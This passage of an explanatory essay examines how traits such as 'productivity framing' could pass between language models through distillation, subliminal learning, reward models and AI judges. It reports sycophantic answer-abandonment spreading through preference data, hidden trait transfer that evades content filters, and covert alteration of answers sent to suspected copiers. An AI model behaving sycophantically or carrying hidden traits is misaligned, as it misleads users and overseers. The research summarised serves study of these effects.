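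Their explanation for the smaller effect is still convincing. In both sets of rated answers, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in things like length and tone. Such pairs, like the one about work-life balance in the first section, provide little training signal to change a model's position.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 requests. They rewarded the supportive answers in one version of the experiment and the opposing answers in the other. In the smaller Llama model, already fine-tuned on WildChat, DPO raised support for work-life balance and labour rights by 0.50 when it rewarded support, and raised opposition by 0.30 when it rewarded opposition. PPO hardly changed the model in the first case and moved it by less than 0.10 in the second.

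Preference training can therefore change how a model describes work, if the answers in each pair present different views of work and the method allows large changes. Developers who wanted to weaken productivity framing could write pairs of answers whose advice is equally good but framed differently. Ordinary preference data probably contains few such pairs.

### Models that give the wrong name

Alpaca's developers said where their data came from, but many companies do not, so researchers have looked for traces of copying in finished models. One of the most noticeable is when a model names another company when asked who made it.

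In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from eight developers. They asked about each model's maker, team and location, using prompts designed to get past the model's standard reply, and counted answers that contradicted the facts. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers most often. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao hardly ever did. Of the cases where Qwen-Max clearly claimed to be another company's model, 32% involved Claude.

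Two of the study's other findings make it risky to read these results as a ranking of who copied most. Microsoft openly built Phi-4 with a great deal of text from GPT models, yet Phi-4 did not get the highest score. Its answers mostly named Microsoft as its developer, sometimes together with OpenAI. Lee and colleagues suspect that Microsoft had carefully edited the data about the model's identity. A name such as "ChatGPT" is easier to delete than a productivity frame, because no search term would find the frame.

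The other complication is that some base models misidentified themselves more often than their fine-tuned versions. On the study's stricter measure, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B did so in 29% of attempts, more than Qwen-Max at 25%, while the version fine-tuned by Meta did so in 8%. For the three Qwen 2.5 models that Lee and colleagues tested in both versions, the rate fell from 17–21% before fine-tuning to almost zero afterward.

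Lee and colleagues take this to mean that base models show more distillation. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model its own name, and base models have not been fine-tuned. Their mistakes therefore cannot come from instruction data copied for fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues also point to chatbot output on public web pages as a source, and synthetic pretraining text is another possibility. A wrong name is therefore evidence that the training data included another model's text, but not that a company copied that text deliberately. Models may also have invented some of the wrong names.

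The researchers also had an AI judge rate how closely models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63 and Qwen-Max 4.17, while an earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24. These scores are weak evidence of copying, partly because many of the requests were mathematics problems, where good answers tend to look alike.

A small training experiment by Lee and colleagues is more informative. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on the data they used for the comparison. On one set of difficult requests, its similarity to GPT-4o was 3.55 after one pass through the data and 4.22 after three. After the first pass, it scored 1.62 out of 2 for style but only 1.13 for content. These scores probably exaggerate how similar the model would be to GPT-4o on new requests, because they tested it on requests it had trained on. Still, style seems to transfer sooner than content, so a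 student model that sounds like its teacher may not yet have the teacher's priorities.

### The disputes of 2026

Since Alpaca, copying has become much larger in scale and more secretive. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Reported targets |
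|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive requests |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which suggests that the company wanted the most capable teacher available. DeepSeek's share was only about 1%, but it included tasks in which Claude graded answers, so Claude's judgements, as well as its prose, could influence a student model.

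Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and it also uses its post to argue for restrictions on exporting chips to China. It could see the requests and accounts, but not what the companies later put into their training data. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, according to Just Security.

On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies accused DeepSeek of running campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and said Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes the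 advisory as calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations as baseless the next day. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry added that US developers' own reports show them distilling Chinese models extensively. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", as quoted in Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

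The two governments disagree about whether the companies broke rules and how much they depend on American models. The ministry has a point that text moves in both directions, which matters more for the spread of a frame. Olmo 3, an American model, was trained partly on text generated by Alibaba's Qwen3. If Qwen models had themselves been trained on text from Claude or GPT, as the advisory alleges, some habits could have passed from American models to Chinese ones and back.

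### How much life advice the copied data contains

Copying instruction data from other companies' assistants probably doesn't spread much productivity framing, judging by the reported targets. Like most of Olmo 3's synthetic text, these targets leave little room for views about how to live. Anthropic's example of a suspicious prompt is a request for an "expert data analyst" who delivers "data-driven insights", which is the language of work used for a task that is itself about work.

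Personal advice could matter even if it made up only a small share of the 16 million exchanges. One percent would be 160,000 examples, about three times the size of Alpaca. Anthropic does not give the true share, which could be far lower. The most important examples for answers about success are probably those that respond to similar requests. A company that copied only code would still need such examples, perhaps from its own staff, an older public dataset or another assistant. The disputes provide little evidence about which source it would use.

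The evidence on refusals also suggests that the subject of the copied text matters. Anthropic warns that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, yet the models that Bhatia and colleagues trained on WildChat did pick up GPT-3.5's reluctance to take sides. Both can be true if student models mainly learn the habits shown in the answers they copy. WildChat contained refusals because users asked questions that provoked them, whereas a company collecting working code would get few. By the same reasoning, a teacher's productivity framing would spread mainly through answers to questions about how to live.

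Copied advice may differ from the advice the teacher model gives ordinary users. The Next Web reports that the US agencies advised AI companies to consider subtly altering their answers to suspected copiers without telling the copiers. A student model trained on altered answers could pick up a slant that the original assistant does not have.

Large amounts of coding and agent data might also affect a model's advice without passing on anyone's opinion. In most of these examples, the assistant breaks a task into steps, and success means finishing it. A model trained mainly on them might start to treat a question about what makes a good year as another project to complete. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same coding tasks, one with human solutions and one with an assistant's, and then ask both about success. If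 both moved towards productivity framing, the cause would be the kind of work in the data. If only the copy trained on the assistant's solutions moved, the framing might have come from the assistant, even though none of its solutions mentioned how to live.

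## Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from text that never mentions it, even from lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. If productivity framing can spread in the same way, a developer could remove all self-help advice from copied data and still pass the framing on through unrelated material such as coding solutions. Nobody appears to have tested this. Most of the experiments concern favourite animals, so applying their results to an assistant's view of success is an inference.

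### From number lists to a favourite animal

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers give a chat model, the teacher, an instruction saying that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
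4. The student starts as the same chat model without the instruction, and the researchers fine-tune it on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal and compare its answers with those it gave before training.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, student models trained on the output of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Preferences also passed through code and step-by-step mathematics, though the effect varied more between animals.

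Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary prose could do the same. They instructed a teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences such as "The software update greatly improved system performance". A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They then trained students, which were copies of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the paraphrases. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a teacher with no such instruction. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and there was no clear effect for owls. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, its students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often, even though a developer who read such data for signs of the preference would find nothing to remove.

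### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It applies when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose that further training changes the teacher's weights by Δ. To a first approximation, its outputs on the number task then shift by *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight does. The student's first training step tries to close that gap. If the step reduces the squared difference between the outputs, and *η* is the step size, it changes the student's weights by

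$$u = \eta J^\top J \Delta$$

This change points at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's, because

$$\Delta \cdot u = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on its number lists. Otherwise, training the student to match the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other changes. If the student has different starting weights, the guarantee no longer holds, because its *J* is different and the gap it must close includes every other difference between the two models. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that even with shared starting weights, the guarantee covers only the first training step.

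In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues that shows the effect in a small image model. A teacher first learns to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then learns only to match three spare outputs of the teacher, which have no assigned meaning, on images of random noise. The student becomes able to recognise digits without having seen any.

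The owl teacher doesn't quite fit this account, because its instruction doesn't change its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction changes a model's activations, the values it computes while processing text. The researchers found that much of this change amounts to adding one fixed direction, or steering vector, and that training on the teacher's number lists gave the student a similar direction. When they removed the direction from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, the resulting lists passed on almost none of the preference.

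The link between a direction for cats and particular numbers seems to be largely an accident of one model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if the link between animals and numbers were meaningful. Another family of models would have different accidental links, so the same lists of numbers should have little effect on it.

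### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> and adds a correction, which it builds from two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and *α* scales the correction. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

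In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists at different ranks. At rank 8, the share of answers naming cats rose from 9.5% to 39.0%, but at rank 256 it was 1.2%. The share naming wolves peaked at 50.4% at rank 32, up from 8.9%. Full fine-tuning removed the effect.

Changing the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, also removed most of the effect. The student named cats in 39.0% of answers with Qwen's default prompt and in 2.6% with an empty one. The effect persisted after a change of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, and it appeared for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had found in open models.

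Feng and colleagues replied in November. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on the preference best. With about 26,000 number lists, students named cats in 87% of answers at rank 1 and in 3% after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating lists was no substitute for adding new ones, since at high ranks forty passes over the same 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over the 26,000.

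Their explanation is that a student with many adjustable weights and few lists can memorise them. If LoRA restricts the student, or there are too many lists to memorise, becoming more like the teacher may be the simplest way to fit them. Penalising large changes to the weights had the same result, raising the share of answers naming cats from 0% to about 80% at rank 128 with 10,000 lists.

This refutes the claim that the effect requires LoRA, but the figures probably overstate how often it would happen by accident. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate at which each student showed the preference most strongly. A developer would be more likely to choose the rate at which the student best predicted new text from the teacher. When Feng and colleagues tried that, students still picked up preferences for cats and dolphins at low ranks, but hardly picked up preferences for owls and dogs at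 any rank. Differences in set-up also seem to explain some contradictory results. Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time, while Nief and colleagues found almost no effect in the same model.

### Students from another family

Later research supports the need for related models more than the need for LoRA. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that in the original work a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They tested whether a skill could pass through ordinary instruction data. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated Alpaca instructions, and removed anything about letters or spelling. They then trained two students on the answers, one from the same Qwen model and one from Nvidia's Nemotron. Control students learned from a Qwen model without the letter-counting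 training.

Feng and colleagues made a similar comparison with a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model.

| Teacher's data | Measure | Student from the same model | Student from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 Alpaca answers (Dubiński and colleagues) | Correct letter counts | 44.1% (control 26.6%) | 9.5% (control 9.3%) |
| 1 million number lists (Feng and colleagues) | Answers naming cats | 57–80% | A few per cent (0% before training) |

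Nemotron could learn to count letters, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. The Llama student in the second row did change, so hidden transfer between model families is possible, but the effect was small and required a million examples of an artificially strong preference. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the transfer of social biases depends strongly on how compatible the teacher and student are.

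Prose can carry a trait between model families more easily, apparently because filters miss faint hints of it. Andrew Draganov and colleagues gave teacher models a preference, for example for Catholicism, and had them answer Alpaca instructions. The preference passed to other families even after an AI judge had removed answers that hinted at it. Feng and colleagues examined the Catholicism data and found words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment" in about one answer in 200. In a sample of the answers, a different judge rejected about half of those with such words but only 2% of the others. When they generated new data and filtered it with this judge, students trained on it at rank 1 named Catholicism about half as often.

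Productivity framing could leave similar hints in text about unrelated subjects. A teacher model might "streamline" a recipe or give a history essay "key takeaways", and a filter designed to remove advice about success would keep both answers. Because these hints are visible in the text, though faint, a student model could learn them without sharing the teacher's weights.

### From an animal to a frame

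A frame is more complicated than a favourite animal because it includes how a model treats a subject, not just how often it mentions it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared students of teachers that loved or hated the same thing. When asked which animal they loved, students of a cat-loving teacher named cats in 42% of answers and students of a cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had mostly picked up the topic without the attitude. The colour crimson gave the opposite result. Students named it as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it.

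If frames are passed on like the cat preference, a student might start to mention work more often without treating it as the measure of a good life. A teacher that constantly criticised overwork might have the same effect as one that praised ambition, and a count of work-related words could not distinguish between these teachers.

Broader traits can also pass through number lists, at least under favourable conditions. Blank and colleagues added steering vectors to teacher models for traits such as happiness, conciseness and Shakespearean language, and the student models picked up these traits. In their experiments, a trait transferred only when its steering vector could change the model's behaviour directly. Productivity framing would probably meet this condition, since it should be easy to steer a model towards advice about goals. The rule isn't fully reliable, though, because Blank and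 colleagues found no transfer of preferences for frogs and rabbits in Qwen2.5-7B, but Feng and colleagues later transferred both in the same model at rank 1.

The traits also differ in strength. An instruction to think about owls all the time creates an extreme trait, while an ordinary assistant might use productivity framing only slightly more often than its base model would. Arthur Conmy's *open distillation of hereditary traits 1* (2026) proposes a more realistic design, in which the teacher is a released model with a trait of its own, such as Gemma 3 27B's high rate of negative emotion.

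### Copying between companies and within one

Hidden transfer is unlikely to have spread productivity framing far between developers, because they usually build on different base models. Number lists, code or mathematics from Claude should do little to change how another company's model describes success. If that company removed advice about how to live from the data it copied, along with fainter hints of the framing in other prose, it would probably stop most of the spread through that data.

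Companies that build on the same open model are the exception. If two otherwise unconnected companies fine-tune the same version of Llama and one trains on the other's outputs, their models share starting weights.

Filtering is less reliable when a company distils its own models. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that developers often get better results by starting the student from weights derived from the teacher's, which also favours hidden transfer. Such a company can also generate far more than the 500,000 examples with which full fine-tuning transferred a preference for cats. But real training data is much more varied than number lists, and Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much the effect matters in production.

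Shared starting weights also limit what the student can inherit, because if the base model already had productivity framing, the student has it from the start and hidden transfer adds nothing. The worrying case is when preference optimisation gives an assistant the frame and the company then trains a fresh copy of the same base model on code the assistant wrote. The frame could return even if the data never mentioned success. If the company pretrained a new base model instead, the two models would no longer share starting weights, and the theory predicts a much weaker effect.

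A company could look for hidden traits before training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs a teacher's instruction from its outputs. From the owl data, the method recovered an instruction to be "passionately in love with" owls. The company could also run the coding experiment suggested earlier, replacing the human solutions with code from a version of the assistant without the productivity framing. Feng and colleagues ask their student models to "Describe your perfect weekend" and count the animals in the answers. The same question would show whether a student model trained only on code had started to describe weekends spent getting ahead on work.

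## Reward models and AI judges

A student model that imitates a teacher's answers will tend to use a frame about as often as the teacher does. Training a model to score well can make the frame much more common than that, because the training keeps increasing the share of higher-scoring answers. If a reward model or AI judge scores answers about goals slightly higher than answers about friends, that slant could therefore have a larger effect than the same slant in copied answers.

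### From scores to answers

To train an assistant with a reward model, a developer has the assistant write several answers to a request. The reward model scores each answer, and the developer updates the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developer repeats this for many requests, usually with a penalty that keeps the assistant close to the original model.

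The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers in which a person or an AI judge preferred one. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here *r(x, y)* is the score of answer *y* to request *x*, and the left side is the probability that a judge prefers *y*<sub>1</sub>. Answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.

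Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for the assistant that this training approximates:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times the exponential of its reward, rescaled by *Z<sub>x</sub>* so that the probabilities add up to one. *β* sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty for changing the model. "Base" means the model before reward training, usually one that has already been through SFT.

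Suppose an assistant can give only two answers to the question about a successful year, one about weekly targets and one about seeing friends, and the reward model scores the first at 1 and the second at 0.

| | Answer about targets | Answer about friends |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 40% | 60% |
| After, with *β* = 1 | 64% | 36% |
| After, with *β* = 3 | 93% | 7% |

With *β* = 1, the answer about targets has a weight of 0.4 × *e*, or 1.09, and the answer about friends has a weight of 0.6. Dividing each weight by their total gives shares of 64% and 36%. Adding the same number to both scores would not change the shares, which depend only on the difference between the scores. An answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero, so in theory a reward model can amplify a frame only if the language model could already produce it.

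### Agency and communion in ten reward models

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to produce scores. Christian and colleagues tested whether the original model's values remain after this training, using ten leading open reward models. Six were built from Meta's Llama 3 models and four from Google's Gemma 2.

The researchers used 54 versions of a question, half about the best thing, as in "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half about the worst. The reward models scored answers from a word list that psychologists had developed and validated for measuring agency and communion. The agency words include "success", "skills" and "capability", and the communion words include "love", "friends" and "relationships". The researchers then ranked the words by score and compared the median ranks of the agency and communion words.

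When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which rules out the explanation that Llama-based models give agency words higher scores whatever the question.

The averages differed by about two fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* between 0.40 and 0.43), which is a clear difference but leaves a lot of overlap. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random result from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

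Christian and colleagues also searched the vocabulary that the models share for the ten highest-scoring words:

| Reward models | Communion words in top ten | Agency words in top ten | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-based | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama-based | 3.67 | 2.33 | 4 |

These are averages across the models in each family. Communion words outnumber agency words in both rows, and even for the Llama-based models they rank higher within the top ten, at an average position of 3.75 compared with 6.67 for agency words. The study therefore shows that Llama-based reward models favor achievement more than Gemma-based ones do, but not that they favor it over relationships.

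Agency is also a much wider category than productivity. Llama's top-ranking agency words include "Freedom" and "Opportunity", and someone could value freedom because it lets them work less. A separate ranking of "success", "skills" and similar words, without "freedom", would better test for productivity framing.

One-word answers can be hard to interpret. At the end of one training run, the top five entries for a Llama-based reward model included ".SUCCESS", which looks like a fragment of computer code, along with "LOVE", "LIFE" and "groot". Earlier work by Christian and others found that near-optimal answers of up to nine tokens showed similar patterns to the single words. But nine tokens is too short for advice, and asking for "the greatest thing ever" is different from asking how to have a good year.

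### Where the difference comes from

The difference was already present in the models the reward models were built from. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. They found the same pattern in both the chat and base versions.

They also turned the reward formula around. If reward training changes one model into another, the change in an answer's log probability reveals its reward, up to a scale and a constant. One can therefore take any two models and ask what reward would turn the first into the second. Very unlikely words can produce huge and meaningless differences, so the researchers weighted each word by its average probability in the two models:

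$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here *p* is the word's probability in the first model and *q* its probability in the second. For "the greatest thing ever", the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B is highest for "Freedom", lowest for a formatting mark and second lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

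This traces the difference to pretraining, though both models date from 2024 and may have learned from AI-written pages as well as human ones.

Christian and colleagues tested whether enough preference data would erase the original model's leaning. They trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same data and settings for both. They used one dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, and samples of between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another.

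Training both reward models on the same 77,000 pairs narrowed the gap between them, but only during roughly the first third of training, and some of the gap remained. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "marriages" and "families" and fell for "accuracy". About 100,000 pairs from the other dataset closed most of the gap.

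That threshold may not hold for other models. The team's reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close the gap with either family. Another group's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

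The results suggest that one company's model could influence another's without supplying any text. A developer who trains a Gemma-based assistant with a Llama-based reward model may give it some of Llama's leaning towards agency. However, Christian and colleagues did not train assistants with these reward models, so nobody knows how much of the leaning would reach ordinary advice. The Qwen result is also evidence against the idea that every recent model has absorbed the same achievement-centred values.

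### Answers rated by another company's model

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many developers have an AI judge rate answers instead. Cui, Yuan and colleagues made this practical for developers of open models with *UltraFeedback* (2023). They collected 63,967 requests and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Alpaca. GPT-4 then scored all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

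Neither the answer about targets nor the answer about friends contains a false statement, so two of these criteria can hardly distinguish them. Any preference between the answers would have to come from helpfulness or instruction-following, where GPT-4 had more discretion over what counted as useful. The instructions to the answering models may also have mattered. One of them, which *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reprints and reuses, was to produce content that is "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful". That wording might encourage lessons and plans, though this is a guess.

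Other developers soon trained on GPT-4's ratings. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that, for each request, the makers of the chat model Zephyr used the answer GPT-4 scored highest as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. The paper describes fine-tuning on this data as distillation, since models wrote the answers and GPT-4 graded them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 60,816 of the same requests among the sources of its preference data.

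Developers may choose a judge for practical reasons rather than for its tastes. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared several GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 models as judges on 10,000 UltraFeedback requests. Assistants trained on the strongest judges' ratings performed about equally well on benchmarks, and the developers chose GPT-4o because it was cheap, fast and easy to use. Judges that lead to similar benchmark results may still disagree about what makes a year successful.

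Preference data can also pass on a trait that no single pair shows. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined how often Olmo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after preference optimisation. Yet only 4% of the preference examples had more than one turn, and the researchers found no clear case of an assistant giving in to an objection.

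Most of the increase came from the half of the data in which Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives way 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. Training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, with answers from 23 open models, produced less than half of the original increase.

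Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the student's rate depended strongly on

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where *s<sub>C</sub>* is how often the model behind the preferred answers gives way and *s<sub>R</sub>* is the rate for the model behind the rejected ones. If productivity framing worked the same way, a teacher that used it in 60% of answers, paired with one that used it in 20%, would give a value of 1.1 and push the student towards the frame. Two teachers that both used it in 60% would give zero. What matters is whether the larger model uses the frame more than the smaller one, and nobody appears to have measured that for the Qwen models.

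This transfer also crossed model families, with Qwen's answers changing both Olmo 3 and the Llama-based Tülu 3. Number lists would be unlikely to have this effect. Removing life advice from preference data might therefore not keep out another company's framing. However, sycophancy is a habit of responding to pressure and may spread more easily than a view of success.

The closest evidence on advice concerns practical help. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) wrote requests like that of someone who has lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. They removed the purely supportive sentences from each answer and checked whether anything useful remained. When a request combined distress with a practical constraint, OLMo 2 7B gave comfort instead of help 52.3% of the time, both before and after supervised fine-tuning. The rate fell to 13.8% after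 preference optimisation.

Preference optimisation therefore seems to make advice more goal-directed, at least when the user has asked for practical help. Giving such advice is different from treating goals as the point of life. Ariel and Laban also tested requests for empathy alone, where unrequested problem-solving would be a better sign of a productivity habit. It appeared in 41.9% of Mistral 7B's answers and, on average, in 8.2% of answers from seven leading models. In OLMo 2 it became rarer over training, mostly during SFT, which doesn't support the idea that preference optimisation creates the habit. AI judges scored the OLMo 2 answers, and in a separate check such judges agreed only moderately with outside human raters about this kind of failure.

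### Related models and shared tastes

A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback requests. They trained a separate student model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge contests between the students. Their bias score compares a judge's verdicts on its own student with another judge's verdicts on the same student. If a student wins 60% of contests when its teacher judges and 40% when the other judge does, the score is 20%, because 60 is 20% above the average of 50.

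| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures disagreement between two judges and would also be near zero if both had the same bias, so the last row doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased. Li and colleagues found that the problem was worse for subjective questions, which would include advice about how to live. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar bias on knowledge and reasoning questions, where judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves.

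Using the same model to write training answers and judge preference pairs could reinforce a frame at two stages of training. For Olmo 3, GPT-4.1 wrote answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and later judged preference pairs. If it used productivity framing and favoured other models' answers that did the same, preference training would strengthen the framing Olmo 3 had learned during SFT.

Using judges from several companies might not solve the problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, compared eight judges. Models from xAI, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google and Anthropic agreed more with one another than with models from Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek. One small Qwen model trained on human choices predicted human preferences better than a majority vote of all eight. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) likewise found that averaging several AI judges added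 little, while averaging more people helped a lot.

AI judges differ in their preferences, however. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given quality. That figure covers only comparisons in which both judges gave consistent verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, and without that filter it falls to about 70%. Cao and colleagues conclude that judges mostly detect the same qualities but weigh them differently. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also finds that judges' preferences differ, including whether they favour longer answers.

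None of these studies tests how judges respond to different framings of success. Cao and colleagues list 87 qualities, including warmth, empathy and "goal directedness", but none concerns achievement. Goal directedness is listed beside relevance and focus, so it probably means sticking to the user's purpose. An answer about friends can do that as well as one about targets.

AI judges show a strong shared taste in fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with stories by ordinary models. They preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, though their tastes varied a great deal. A panel of AI judges preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs, with hardly any variation among the judges.

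Advice about success may be similar, because reasonable people would disagree about which answer is better. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that reward models and AI judges match average human ratings less well when people disagree or when two answers are of similar quality. In such cases, a consistent AI preference could have a large effect. If a judge preferred the answer about targets as reliably as the panel preferred those stories, that answer's share would rise from 40% to about 98% with *β* = 1. A preference as weak as the human one would raise it to only 45%.

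Researchers could find the real figure without training a model. They would write many pairs of equally good answers to open questions about success, with the same length and format, but with one answer framed around productivity and the other around friends. Reward models, AI judges and a varied group of people would then choose between them. Rewriting each pair so that the answer about friends also has numbered steps would show whether a judge favours productivity framing or just numbered lists.

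## Synthetic text in pretraining

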